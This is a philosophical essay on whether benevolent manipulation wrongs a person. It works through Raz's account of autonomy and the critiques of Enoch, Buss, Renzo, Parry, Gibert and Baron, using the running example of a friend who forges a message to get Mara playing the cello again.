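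Independence is a separate condition of autonomy. Suppose Mara loses her internet connection for a month, either because of a storm or because Ilan cut the cable on purpose. Her options and mental abilities are the same in both cases. On Raz's view, the storm need not invade her autonomy, but Ilan does, because he intentionally interferes with her life. Raz writes that independence "cannot be reduced to any of the others" and "designates one of the proper relations between people". Penner, who quotes these remarks in *Taking Raz Seriously*, thinks commentators have paid the condition too little attention and argues that it is the part of autonomy that private law, such as contract and property law, mainly protects.

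Steven Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that interference by other people affects the value of our options less than philosophers commonly maintain. This gives some reason to doubt that it matters so much whether an obstacle comes from a person or from the weather. But Wall's claim is about options, and he accepts that people can lose their autonomy in another way. He imagines someone with excellent mental capacities whose surroundings another person controls in order to steer how he uses those capacities. Wall says that, intuitively, this person is not living on his own terms.

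### Options, decisions and contempt

Raz holds that coercion and manipulation both invade a person's independence. Coercion removes options, whereas manipulation leaves them alone and instead "perverts" how a person makes decisions, "forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Lost options do not fully explain the objection to coercion, however. If Ilan threatened to get Mara fired unless she stopped watching one of her hundreds of channels, she would lose almost nothing, but she could still be furious. Raz says a coercer may insult a person by treating her as someone who does not run her own life. He thinks a social convention has grown out of the fact that coercion usually narrows people's options and manipulation usually distorts their decisions. Under this convention, both acts express disregard or even contempt, whatever their effects in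 a given case.

Raz means what such acts express, not what anyone feels. Ilan may adore Mara and even think she is the better musician, but the forgery could still convey that her own judgment about how to spend her evenings doesn't count.

But a meaning that rests on convention can vary. Raz accepts that the symbolic importance of an option, such as the right to vote, differs between cultures. He also thinks that coercion by an ideal liberal state would not insult its citizens, because a public morality committed to protecting their autonomy would guide it. Ilan has a weaker claim to this exemption. He also means well, but he is trying to improve Mara's evenings, not protect her autonomy, and no public rule sets out what he may do to her. He would have a better case if the two of them had a long-standing habit of tricking each other and laughing about it later.

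### Is manipulation as serious as coercion?

In the passage on independence, Raz says that coercion and manipulation both invade autonomy, but he does not rank them. In chapter 15 he goes further, saying briefly that manipulating people interferes with their autonomy in much the same way and to the same degree as coercing them, and that the same conditions should govern the use of either.

Raz holds that manipulation is, at least generally, as serious as coercion. He can hardly mean that every act of manipulation is as bad as every act of coercion, because he allows that coercion matters less when the options it removes are trivial. Coercion doesn't have a single level of seriousness anyway. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which Burra sets against Raz, surveys areas of law from contracts to forced confessions and concludes that how much pressure counts as coercion depends on what is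 at stake.

Comparing two of Ilan's tactics, the threat to Mara's job and the forged message, makes the general rule easier to judge. The threat removes one of her options, because she can no longer watch videos and be sure of keeping her job. The forged message leaves all her options open, and she can put the cello down whenever she likes.

The forged message damages Mara's judgment more than the threat does. Once Ilan has made the threat, playing really is the prudent choice, and Mara can work this out without error unless she is too frightened to think. After the forgery, she is reasoning from a false belief. That belief may also affect decisions Ilan never had in mind. For instance, she might turn down a place in another group out of loyalty to the old one.

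Mara has to know about the threat for it to work, so she knows that Ilan made her play, can resent him for it, and has an excuse if anyone asks why she gave in. The forgery works only while she doesn't know about it. Years later she might describe her return to music as her own decision, prompted by a kind word from old friends. This seems to matter particularly for authorship, since a coerced person at least knows which parts of her life someone else decided.

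Mara could defy the threat by calling Ilan's bluff or warning her employer, but she might lose her job. She would lose nothing by defying the message, but it would never occur to her to try. The message would stop influencing her as soon as she realized what Ilan was doing, whereas understanding a threat does not weaken it.

Neither tactic is worse in every respect, so Raz's comparison is defensible for these two. It is much less plausible for the sulking, which is as visible as the threat and leaves Mara's beliefs alone, but if she resists it she faces only an unpleasant evening. A government that followed Raz's rule strictly would need as strong a justification for a little flattery in a public health campaign as for a fine, which seems excessive. The rule makes more sense as a warning against assuming that manipulation is mild because nobody gets hurt or loses an option.

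### Why not manipulate people toward the good?

A benevolent manipulator might try to use Raz's claim that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". On this view, a person can live autonomously and badly, but then her autonomy adds no value to her life. Raz also thinks that people lose nothing important when they lack the option of doing evil.

Suppose Mara's videos are worse than idle, because she spends her evenings enjoying the humiliation of strangers. By Raz's own standard, her autonomy is worth nothing while she does this. Ilan could then say that tricking her into playing the cello destroys nothing of value and adds something good.

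Raz does not set out a reply to Ilan, but his theory supplies one:

1. Autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good, so blocking a bad pursuit does not by itself destroy anything valuable.
2. In a society like ours, however, living well involves pursuing good things that one has largely chosen for oneself. Other people can supply the options and the education, but they cannot do the choosing.
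3. Choosing for oneself requires independence, and coercion and manipulation take this away whatever their aim.
4. They also tend to do damage beyond the bad pursuit. A prison sentence closes off good options along with the bad one.
5. Someone who wants people to live autonomously and well should therefore use coercion or manipulation only to protect or promote autonomy itself.

This explains an unusual combination in Raz's politics. He is a perfectionist, meaning he thinks governments may promote good ways of life, but in *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) he recommends doing so without coercion, while maintaining the general conditions for autonomy and for a variety of worthwhile lives. Robert George's *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) discusses the challenge this poses to liberals who think the state should take no view about how to live. Raz would let the law discourage victimless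 immoral conduct but not criminalize it. The remark in chapter 15 also rules out manipulating people into better lives, which a government might otherwise think permissible because manipulation is not coercion.

The reply is weakest at the third step. Raz values the capacity for autonomy for the sake of exercising it, and the capacity requires independence. If Mara would only have used her independence to enjoy other people's humiliation, it is not obvious what she loses when Ilan takes it away for an evening. Raz needs either the fourth step or the point about contempt to explain this.

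The fourth step works well for prison but less well for a clever trick, because manipulation can be precise. A forged message might move Mara from one chair to another for two hours and affect nothing else. Often the effects will spread further, as with the place in another quartet, and manipulators are probably too confident that they can foresee where a false belief will lead. But this reason for caution depends on the facts of the case, and it would not count against a manipulator who really could confine the effects.

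The remaining objection, that manipulation expresses contempt, has the advantage of not depending on consequences. Ilan treats Mara as someone whose decisions he may arrange, regardless of how she would have spent the evening. But Raz bases the meaning of the act on a convention, so the objection is only as strong and as widespread as the convention. It is also no longer quite an objection about the value of autonomous living. Someone who finds it convincing is probably moved by the idea that Mara is entitled to run her own life even when she runs it badly, which is hard to reconcile with Raz's claim about the good.

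The fifth step has a further complication, because Raz accepts coercion that serves people's autonomy, and Burra notes that Raz thinks many paternalistic measures do this. If the same conditions apply to manipulation, he has to accept some manipulation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. The teacher arguably undermined the student's autonomy briefly but enhanced it overall. Ilan could argue the same if Mara's phone habit had become so strong that she could no longer plan an evening. He could not if the trick merely replaced videos with Bach, because that would improve her evenings but not her autonomy.

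### Enoch's corrections

In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), Enoch notes that philosophers rarely discuss these chapters in detail despite their influence. He concludes that Raz makes two claims that are too strong, that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options do not matter to its value.

If Enoch is right, Ilan's argument fails at its first step. Mara's choosing for herself can have some value even when she chooses something bad, and a manipulator who overrides her choice must justify the loss of that value. The value may be small, and a large enough benefit might outweigh it, but Ilan could no longer say that he had destroyed nothing.

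Wall independently reaches a similar view in *Autonomy and Options*, arguing that for at least some people, an adequate range of options may have to include some that are immoral in some respect. He adds that a set of excellent options does nothing for a person's autonomy if none of them engages her. A town that offered Mara only chamber music, Latin and volunteering might leave her with no way to live on her own terms, even if the activities were admirable.

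This correction makes it easier for Raz to object to benevolent manipulation, but it creates a problem elsewhere in his theory. He says that a government takes nothing important from people when it discourages bad options, because those options are worthless. If bad options have some value for autonomy, the government needs a better justification for discouraging them. Enoch therefore considers which of Raz's political arguments would need revising.

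On coercion, Enoch argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than others have appreciated. Whether Mara is autonomous depends on her relations with other people as well as on her own mind and options, so the storm and the cut cable can affect her autonomy differently. This gives Raz a better starting point for explaining manipulation than any theory based only on a person's psychology.

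Enoch's 2025 chapter also discusses manipulation, and his earlier paper on nudging shows why it is the harder case. In that paper, Enoch lists coercion, narrowing someone's options and deception as standard offenses against autonomy, and adds manipulation with a "perhaps". It is easy to say what a threat or a lie does to a person's choice, but much manipulation involves neither. Enoch finds it about as hard to explain how manipulation offends against autonomy as to explain how nudging does. His own explanation relies on distinguishing sovereignty, or having the final say over one's choices, from non-alienation, or living in line with one's deep commitments. Raz's word "perverts" identifies the problem but doesn't explain it, since one still needs to know which ways of forming a preference are proper.

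### Buss's objection

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that this approach is mistaken. She wrote that our obligation not to manipulate or deceive one another, when we have one, has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She argued that manipulators do not take away people's ability to choose, and usually count on them to make a choice. She also argued that an autonomous person could rationally stay open to manipulation, because a lot of it is harmless and some of it is valuable.

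In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) set out the part about choice as an argument about deception. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances. Deception does not prevent this, so it does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else. When Mara reads the forged message and decides to play, she does what she thinks the situation calls for.

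Raz could agree that Mara makes a choice and nobody has taken any options from her. He would reject the definition of autonomy in Buss's argument, which covers Mara's state of mind when she chooses but leaves out her relation to Ilan. Unless Buss can show that independence isn't part of autonomy, her argument does not apply to his position.

Martin and Strudler give a different argument against the definition. They use Buss's own example, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, and then abandons her. Cordelia believes that she has committed herself freely and that her choice expresses her deepest values. Martin and Strudler argue that it does not express those values, because Johannes is not the man she thought she was choosing.

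False beliefs alone don't make a choice less autonomous. Columbus was wrong about what lay across the Atlantic, but he chose autonomously because he knew he was gambling. The same would be true if he had trusted an astrologer over the evidence, since the error would have been his own fault. Martin and Strudler propose that a choice expresses a person's autonomy less the deeper her factual error goes, provided the error is neither her fault nor part of a reasonable gamble. In their extreme case, scientists have put a man's brain in a vat, and he thinks he is choosing pancakes for breakfast. They say his choice would fall short of autonomy even if he had ended up in the vat by accident.

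The principle allows for accidents, so it shows that false beliefs can reduce autonomy but not what is special about a manipulator. If the quartet had written to another Mara and the message had reached her by mistake, she would be just as wrong as if Ilan had forged it. Martin and Strudler therefore add that deception in crucial cases is a breach of trust. Cordelia relies on Johannes to tell her the truth about himself, which gives him power over her decisions, and he betrays her. This account fits a lie Ilan tells Mara to her face better than it fits the forgery, where she trusts a message she thinks is from the quartet. Raz's condition of independence covers both cases, because in each Ilan deliberately interferes with her decision.

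Buss's other reason is harder to answer. Her main example is courtship. People who are falling in love hide their weaknesses, pretend to be less interested than they are and choose their moments, and Buss thinks romance may require much of this. Few people would want a life without it. If they would welcome such treatment on reflection, it is odd to say the treatment violates their autonomy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender of autonomy can deny that these are wrongful cases of manipulation. Raz has a reason to do so, because if contempt depends on convention, the conventions of courtship may give playing hard to get a different meaning. But Eric Cave argues in *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, on grounds of autonomy and consistency, that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even when it doesn't involve force, fraud or exploiting someone's desperation.

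Patricia Greenspan similarly doubts that manipulation always interferes with freedom more than ordinary dealings between people do. Her example is Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to enjoy it. They know what the job involves, and they don't treat Tom's opinion as a reason to do it. They catch his apparent enthusiasm and so come to value the job. This example is less of a problem for Raz's account than for one based on lost options, because acquiring a taste from someone's fake pleasure is a fair example of a distorted way of forming a preference. But it is still a very small invasion of autonomy, and hard to treat as comparable to a threat.

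Martin and Strudler concede much of the point about courtship. They agree that deception can be innocent. In their example, a woman returning from military duty in Iraq asks a friend to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend invents a story, and the husband is delighted. They propose that deceiving someone does not violate that person's autonomy if the deceiver reasonably believes he is acting for the person's sake, does not see himself as correcting a defect in the person, and seeks a good that the two share and that cannot exist without the deception. They think the friends in *Much Ado About Nothing* who trick Beatrice and Benedick into admitting their love meet this test. That is debatable, since the friends plainly think the couple's pride needs correcting.

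Ilan could use the test to justify inviting Mara to dinner and surprising her with her old quartet, because the surprise requires deception. This holds only if he isn't trying to cure her phone habit. He could not use the test to justify the forged message. He forges it because he thinks she procrastinates, and she could have enjoyed playing the cello without being lied to.

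## What wrong remains when manipulation leaves the person better off?

Suppose the forged message only benefits Mara. She plays most evenings, sleeps better and never makes a bad decision because of her false belief about the quartet. Many people would still think Ilan owes her an apology, but it is hard to explain what he should apologize for.

If Ilan wronged Mara, it wasn't by harming her, since she ended up better off. If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, manipulating someone to her benefit would not be wrong in any respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, defend this view. If it were true, showing that paternalistic nudges help people would settle the long dispute over them. The view also fits badly with what most of us think about the alternatives to manipulation. If ten minutes of honest conversation would have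 got Mara playing just as reliably, Ilan should have had the conversation, even though it would have left her no better off than the manipulation did. The same goes for Irving, even if he was justified in manipulating Tonya to keep her away from her abusive partner.

One could try to rescue the explanation by looking at risks instead of results. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) sets out a welfarist objection to manipulation, one based on how well people's lives go. Manipulators replace a person's choices with their own, and she is likely to know things about her life that they don't. This is a good reason to distrust benevolent manipulators in general, but it gives Mara no complaint against Ilan if he knows her well, thought hard about it and got it right.

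Perhaps no wrong remains. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, and thinks it seems bad only because its most extreme examples are. He counts as manipulation many of the small non-rational influences that people use to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments. Ilan might crack jokes to settle Mara's nerves before she meets her old quartet, and it would be odd to ask him to apologize. Anyone who thinks a wrong remains therefore has to explain what is wrong with the forged message without condemning the jokes.

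### Working someone like a machine

Many philosophers trace the wrong of manipulation to Immanuel Kant's idea that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Thomas Hill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found in Kant's discussion of respect the thought that we ought to "reason with others rather than to manipulate them". Claudia Mills makes a similar complaint in her remark about causal levers. Ilan asked himself what would get Mara out of her chair, not whether the quartet's feelings gave her a reason to play.

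Gorin's 2018 chapter in the Routledge handbook on paternalism describes manipulation as failing to track reasons. This idea helps Kantians explain why a good outcome does not remove the complaint against manipulation. Ilan treated Mara as something to operate because he chose his method without regard to her reasons, however well her evening went.

Kant's picture of a rational agent is rather intellectual, though, and taking it too literally would leave cold argument as the only decent way to influence anybody. Ilan could not even tell Mara, with feeling, how much he misses hearing her play. Kantians can avoid this by allowing that emotions are often sensible responses to reasons. The jokes are harder to accommodate, since Ilan is also picking a lever because it works when he jokes to calm Mara down. Cohen thinks that the metaphor of operating someone as a mechanism is part of the concept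 of manipulation, but he still thinks that much manipulation is harmless. So Kantians need to explain why some ways of operating Mara are disrespectful, not just say that Ilan operated her.

Massimo Renzo argues in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the encyclopedia quotes at length, that manipulators use a person's agency rather than bypass it. Mara can still respond to reasons, and Ilan's plan depends on this, because the forgery works only if she reads the message, thinks about her old friends and decides to play. On Renzo's account, the wrong is that Ilan uses her ability to serve his own ends, so that her agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". For Kant, rational agency is central to the humanity that we may not use merely as a means. Manipulation would then be an especially direct way of breaking his rule, since the manipulator uses the person's own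 reasoning. The jokes seem to escape this objection, because they help Mara think clearly.

This argument seems aimed at selfish manipulators. If Mara wants to play and Ilan wants her to have what she wants, it is not obvious that he is using her for his own ends. Renzo replies that a manipulator who makes another person's happiness his goal still fails to treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes, where the end is that you reach your goal.

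Mara's goal is to play, and she can drop it whenever she likes, while Ilan's goal is that Mara should play, and if he cares about it enough he will keep pushing after she has lost interest. But if he would stop as soon as she changed her mind, he leaves her free to choose whether to pursue the goal, and her complaint is only that she had no say in how. He would also have the same end if he argued with her honestly, and nobody thinks that honest argument imposes anything. So whose end it was seems to matter less, and the objection must rest on how he pursued it, in particular on Renzo's view that manipulators make people fall short in responding to their reasons.

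Greenspan describes people who don't share the manipulator's end at first but would if they understood the whole situation, although explaining it to them beforehand would destroy their motivation to act. For example, a nervous cellist might play superbly at what she thinks is a rehearsal but freeze if she knows that an audience is listening next door. Greenspan allows that such people may later acknowledge that they share the end. On Renzo's view, the cellist's later gratitude would show that the concert was good for her, but not that she chose to give it.

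### Whose choice was it?

Mara might also feel that her return to music is less of an achievement than it seemed. Enoch develops this thought into a theory of how nudging offends against autonomy, and suggests that the theory applies to manipulation more widely. It does not require that the person reason badly or that anyone deceive her.

Enoch uses his own weakness for desserts to illustrate two parts of the value of autonomy, which he calls sovereignty and non-alienation. When he breaks a diet he cares about deeply, he has sovereignty because he controls what he eats, but he lacks non-alienation because he isn't living by his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, he keeps to the diet but loses control, so he has non-alienation without sovereignty.

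In his main example, Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher, cares about doing so, and is sometimes weak-willed around bacon. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats lunch knows that people tend to choose what is at eye level, so she puts the bacon above or below it. He can still take the bacon without extra trouble, so his sovereignty is intact. He eats a kosher lunch, as his deepest commitments require, so he is not alienated either. Yet Enoch thinks the owner has not treated him quite as one autonomous person should treat another.

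He borrows from the theory of knowledge to find what is missing. If a skilled archer hits the bullseye by luck rather than because of her skill, her shot falls short of the full achievement. Many philosophers think knowledge works the same way. Someone who checks a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago forms a true belief about the time and has a good reason for it. But her belief is true by luck rather than because of that reason, so she doesn't know the time.

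Enoch proposes that full autonomy has this structure as well. A person must have the final say, she must live by her commitments, and she must live by them because she has the final say. If he resists the bacon on his own, we can explain his lunch by saying that it was up to him and that he keeps kosher. If the owner nudges him, that explanation leaves out the nudge, which is an important part of why he ate what he did.

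Many other things also influence what he eats, such as the temperature of the room or a colleague's kind word that morning, so Enoch understands "because" in terms of what a good explanation would mention. We normally explain a fire by the match, not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. The owner's intention matters for the same reason. If she had put the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason, its position would have had the same effect on him, but it would seldom be worth mentioning, and he would lose little or no autonomy. The loss also comes in degrees. If an employer gives his staff excellent reasons to save for retirement, but speaks in a deep voice because people trust deep voices, his choice of voice explains only part of what they do.

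Suppose Mara has been saying for months that she wants to play. Ilan leaves the cello by her chair, and she picks it up and does what she wanted to do by her own choice. On Enoch's account, she has still lost something if a proper explanation of her evening has to mention Ilan's plan. She loses more from the forgery, because Enoch treats deception as an offense against autonomy in its own right. If Mara is instead content with her videos, Ilan also can't claim that she is living by her commitments when she plays.

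Enoch worries that his theory may count giving someone ordinary information as a violation of autonomy. If someone tells him that a dish contains bacon and he leaves it, the remark explains his choice, but the speaker has hardly violated his autonomy. He answers that the information, not the way it was delivered, explains his choice, and that the speaker gives him something to reason with instead of bypassing his reasoning. This suggests a test for the cello case. If a note reading "remember that you could play" would have worked just as well, Ilan has only reminded Mara of an option. If the cello works because it is within reach and her phone is across the room, he has done more than remind her.

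The answer also has a weakness, because to separate telling from nudging, Enoch has to appeal to the bypassing of someone's reasoning, which he admits is a different condition from the one he defends. He can reply that he only set out to diagnose nudges. But anyone who extends the diagnosis to manipulation will want to know whether the broken connection explains the wrong, or whether bypassing explains most of it.

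Another oddity is that the owner seems to have a reason to put bacon at eye level, because Enoch would achieve more by resisting it there. Ilan likewise seems to have a reason to prop Mara's phone on her music stand. Enoch replies that autonomy is often a by-product that one should not aim at directly, and that other reasons can easily outweigh this one. He adds that the result is not absurd where people set each other challenges.

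Even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that Ilan wrongs Mara. Enoch thinks that every effective nudge falls short of the ideal of autonomy, but we don't owe it to everyone to deal with them on ideal terms. He leaves his own chocolate in the department office, which is slightly less autonomous than keeping it beside him and eating moderately, but he doesn't wrong himself. He suggests that a nudge is pro tanto wrong only when the relationship includes a duty not to upset the other person's autonomy in that way and to that extent. In his example, someone brings up vacation plans only after a good dinner, knowing that his partner is then more likely to give in. He probably owes it to her not to bypass her reasoning entirely, but he doesn't have to avoid smiling when he raises the subject.

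Greenspan similarly holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship. On this view, whether Ilan wronged Mara depends largely on what friends owe each other. He might argue that friends may meddle more than strangers because they care more and know more. Bengtson and Midtgaard reject this defense in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*. They consider six possible grounds for it, including beneficence, better knowledge of the other person and shared projects, and argue that none works. If they are right, being Mara's friend doesn't excuse Ilan's forgery, although the two could still have an understanding that permits some tricks.

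### A right over one's own good

Enoch needs a duty to explain why losing autonomy is a wrong, whereas Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, starts from a right. In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026), he compares a person's good with her body and her property. If you borrow my car without asking, drive it carefully and return it with a full tank, you have still used something that was mine to lend. Parry thinks competent people have a similar right to control how others may use their good.

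Parry explained the idea of using someone's good in a 2024 talk under the same title. When we reject a beneficial intervention, he said, others may not justify their actions by its benefits to us. Deceiving a friend or spoiling her evening needs an excuse, and Ilan's excuse is that it was good for Mara. If she has not allowed him to use her good in this way, he is in much the same position as someone who deceived her for nothing. The jokes before the rehearsal are different because they hardly need an excuse.

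Mara didn't know about the forgery, so she never rejected it. If only an actual refusal counted, Ilan could avoid wronging her by giving her no chance to refuse, which can't be right. The LSE summary of Parry's 2026 paper uses a broader formulation, in which people trespass when they seek to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will". This covers the forgery and explains why Mara's wish to play does not excuse the trick, though her consent to it in advance would.

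*Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) applies a closely related idea to policies such as benevolently sexist ones, which are meant to protect women but disregard their authority over their own lives. Such policies are disrespectful because they deny some people's moral power over their own good, even when those people benefit. Ilan would insult Mara in this way if he reasoned with his male friends about their bad habits but used tricks on his female friends.

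Theories of this kind have trouble explaining why paternalism is ever permissible. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) argues against the "exclusionary strategy", which holds that paternalism is wrong because something about the person's situation morally excludes acting for her well-being. It cites earlier work by Parry, Enoch and Daniel Groll for the underlying idea that the wrong has to do with taking her well-being as a reason. Most philosophers think that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong of paternalism. But if Mara's good is excluded from counting in Ilan's favor, it is hard to see how a larger benefit to her could count either.

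The comparison with property doesn't help much here. I may break into your cabin to save a stranger's life because your property right does not cancel my reason to save the stranger. When Ilan acts for Mara's sake alone, only her own benefit could override her right, and she has kept him from using that benefit as a reason. Parry could say that the right no longer holds when her life or her mind is at stake, but he would then need to explain why it still holds when less is at stake.

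Parry's theory is also about paternalism in general, so it implies that threatening Mara's job for her own good would be wrong for the same reason as a benevolent forgery. It explains why Ilan can't excuse the deception by the good it did, but not what made the deception wrong in the first place.

### Is there a special wrong of manipulation?

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that most philosophers misidentify what makes manipulation wrong. They hold what she calls the Reasoning View, on which manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning. Gibert thinks this view is a poor guide to constructing examples of wrongful manipulation, and that it rests on the mistaken idea that manipulating people is wrong when and because it prevents them from acting autonomously.

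Gibert replaces it with the Reductive View, on which the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". These are rights against interference. They are sometimes called autonomy rights, but Gibert denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. For example, someone who reads your diary interferes with you even if this doesn't stop you from acting autonomously.

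On this view, Mara's complaint about the forgery is probably just that Ilan lied to her. The quartet may also have a complaint, because he used its name. Neither complaint depends on whether her evenings improved. If Ilan went into a locked cupboard for the cello, he interfered with her belongings, but if they share the flat and the cupboard, he may have done nothing wrong. His sulking is harder to fault, because Mara has no obvious right to cheerful company.

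This account is down to earth, but it is not clear that every wrongful manipulation violates a right. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts, ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs and may lose her hearing within a year. Suppose a friend wants to keep her at home tonight. He could hide her keys or lie that the band has canceled. Or he could talk truthfully and at length about his deaf uncle until she is too upset to go out. The last tactic seems manipulative and at least somewhat wrong, even though he would neither lie to her nor take her property.

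Gibert could deny that Fatima's friend wrongs her, or appeal to a right against interference with one's mind, which Thomas Douglas discusses in *Protecting Minds* (2026). But a right not to have one's feelings worked on in this way sounds a lot like a right not to be manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that, to avoid being ad hoc, the Reductive View needs rights that we have independent reason to believe in, and enough of them to cover every clear case of wrongful manipulation.

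Renzo also disagrees with Gibert. In *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, he describes how a well-functioning autonomous agent should ideally exercise her practical agency, then argues that manipulation interferes with this process in a distinctive way. If he succeeds, Fatima's friend can wrong her without violating any of the more familiar rights, because he interferes with her attempt to work out what to do. Gibert could answer that interference wrongs someone only if she has a right against it. A chess player who sets a trap also tries to interfere with his opponent's thinking, and the opponent has no complaint. Renzo would then have to say what Fatima is entitled to that the opponent is not. The natural answer is that the opponent, unlike Fatima, agreed to this kind of contest.

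### The meddler's character

So far the complaint has been Mara's. Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, asks what makes being manipulative a vice, which shifts the focus to Ilan's character. She uses Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two extremes. A manipulative person goes too far in influencing others, and the fault can lie in "how and when and to whom and for what sorts of ends" he does it. People at the other extreme keep potentially helpful advice to themselves, or let a drunken guest drive home.

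This account describes benevolent manipulators more fairly than the Kantian argument does. As Mara's friend, Ilan ought to care if she gives up something she loves, and manipulating her is one way of taking that concern too far. Baron takes seriously both egregious manipulativeness and the forms that some people consider virtuous.

A habit of manipulation can be a vice even when each act benefits the person manipulated. Enoch asks readers who see nothing wrong with one well-timed conversation after dinner to imagine a relationship in which almost every interaction is like that. Forging one message in twenty years of friendship is a lapse, but Ilan has a vice if he also arranges Mara's holidays, diet and other friendships by similar methods. He may not realize it. Baron later argued that a manipulator can aim to get his way and be reckless about how he does it, without being aware of this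 intention. Kind people who are sure of their own kindness seem especially prone to this unwitting recklessness.

But people can go too far in influencing others without manipulating them. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want them. Baron's approach therefore needs another account to explain what is wrong with manipulation in particular. It also doesn't fully capture Mara's grievance. If a usually restrained friend forged a message once, we would not call him manipulative, but Mara could still reasonably be angry with him.

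### Does a better end make the wrong smaller?

What wrong remains depends on which of these explanations is right and on what makes the end better. If manipulation is wrong because it harms people or risks harming them, the wrong shrinks as the benefit grows and as the manipulator becomes more likely to be right, until none remains. The same is roughly true if manipulation is bad because the mistakes it causes are bad, provided the person's mistake does her little harm.

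On Baron's view, the end can reduce the wrong, but other things count too. Playing on a drunken guest's vanity to get his car keys may not be excessive, in which case there is no vice for the good end to outweigh. Doing the same to improve his taste in music would be excessive. A good end does not excuse Ilan if he manipulates in the wrong way or far too often.

For Kantians, including Renzo, the wrong is equally serious however good the end is. Ilan uses Mara's reasoning in the same way whether he gives her one pleasant evening or a new career. The same is true of Raz's point about contempt, as long as the convention behind it holds. On Parry's theory, the wrong depends on whether Mara gave permission, and a larger benefit doesn't mean that she did. Most of the rights Gibert has in mind are presumably also violated to the same degree, since a lie that benefits the person who believes it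 is still a lie.

On Enoch's theory, if the end is better because it fits Mara's own commitments, Ilan injures her less, since he no longer alienates her from them. But he still breaks the connection between her choice and the life she leads, so some of the loss remains. If the end is better only because more is at stake, the offense may be even greater. Enoch thinks that footprints painted on a floor to lead people to the stairs offend against autonomy only trivially, because autonomy has little value in such matters. It has much more value in choices about work, friendship and how to spend one's life, which are also the choices in which a benevolent manipulator can promise the largest benefits.

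## Can manipulation deliver the good it aims at?

Ilan could admit that he wronged Mara and still insist that she came out ahead. That assumes a forged message can give her what he wants her to have. It can certainly get her to sit down with the cello. But Ilan wants music to matter in her life again, and some philosophers think that going behind a person's back is a hopeless way to bring about goods of that kind. Their argument goes roughly like this:

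1. Some goods consist partly in pursuing something for the right reasons.
2. A manipulator gets people to pursue it for other reasons.
3. So the people he manipulates get less of these goods than he intends, or none.

If the argument is sound, it is a serious problem for benevolent manipulators, because many of the ends people value most seem to be goods of this kind. The argument concerns what Mara gains, which makes it different from Enoch's point that full autonomy requires a link between her choice and her commitments. It also applies to accidents, since a misdelivered message would deprive her of as much of the good as a forged one.

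Whether she gets less of the good or none of it matters a lot, because even with less she may be better off than she was with her videos.

### Goods that need the right reasons

Sleep is among the goods that manipulation is least likely to spoil. In *Benign Manipulation in Education*, Inon (2022) quotes a parent who lived a mile from the grandparents but drove home by a route that could take 40 minutes so that the baby would fall asleep. Inon counts the detour as manipulation, but it did not make the sleep any worse. The same is true of physical safety and most aspects of health. A seat belt protects a driver even if he wears it only because someone told him a made-up story about a crash.

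Understanding depends little on a person's motive for studying and a great deal on her grounds for believing what she learns. A student who reads history to impress someone can still come to understand how a war began. But if a teacher uses a false proof to convince a class of a true theorem, the students have a true belief without understanding why it is true.

A similar distinction applies to achievement. Someone who took up climbing because of a lie still achieves something when she climbs a mountain, as long as nobody secretly pulls her up.

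Friendship requires more, because a friend cares about the other person for their own sake. Suppose Ilan tells Mara that a lonely colleague is rich and generous, and she starts visiting him hoping for presents. She is not yet his friend, however often she visits. If Ilan instead invents virtues for the colleague and she grows fond of him because of them, her fondness is partly for an imagined version of him.

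Of the goods on this scale, faith may depend most on reasons. In 1689, John Locke argued against religious persecution partly on the ground that true religion consists in inward conviction, which force cannot produce. His critic Jonas Proast replied that force can at least make people consider arguments they would otherwise have ignored, and that those arguments can then convince them. One could make a similar reply about most of the others.

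Mara's cello playing belongs somewhere in the middle. Her skill is her own whatever led her to play, and while playing she can attend to the music for its own sake. But playing in a quartet is partly a matter of friendship, and the forgery does more damage there because it gives her a false idea of what her old friends feel about her. So the trick is better at giving her the parts of music she could enjoy alone.

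### Raz on living wholeheartedly

Raz's theory of well-being makes the argument more precise. In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) summarizes his view that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. Mara could therefore fall short by throwing herself into something worthless, by trying to play well and failing, or by playing beautifully while wishing she were somewhere else.

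The threat to her job would probably make her play half-heartedly, with her mind on her employer. The forged message works better because she sits down gladly. So although Raz thinks manipulation invades autonomy about as seriously as coercion does, his theory of well-being seems to give a benevolent meddler some reason to prefer manipulation.

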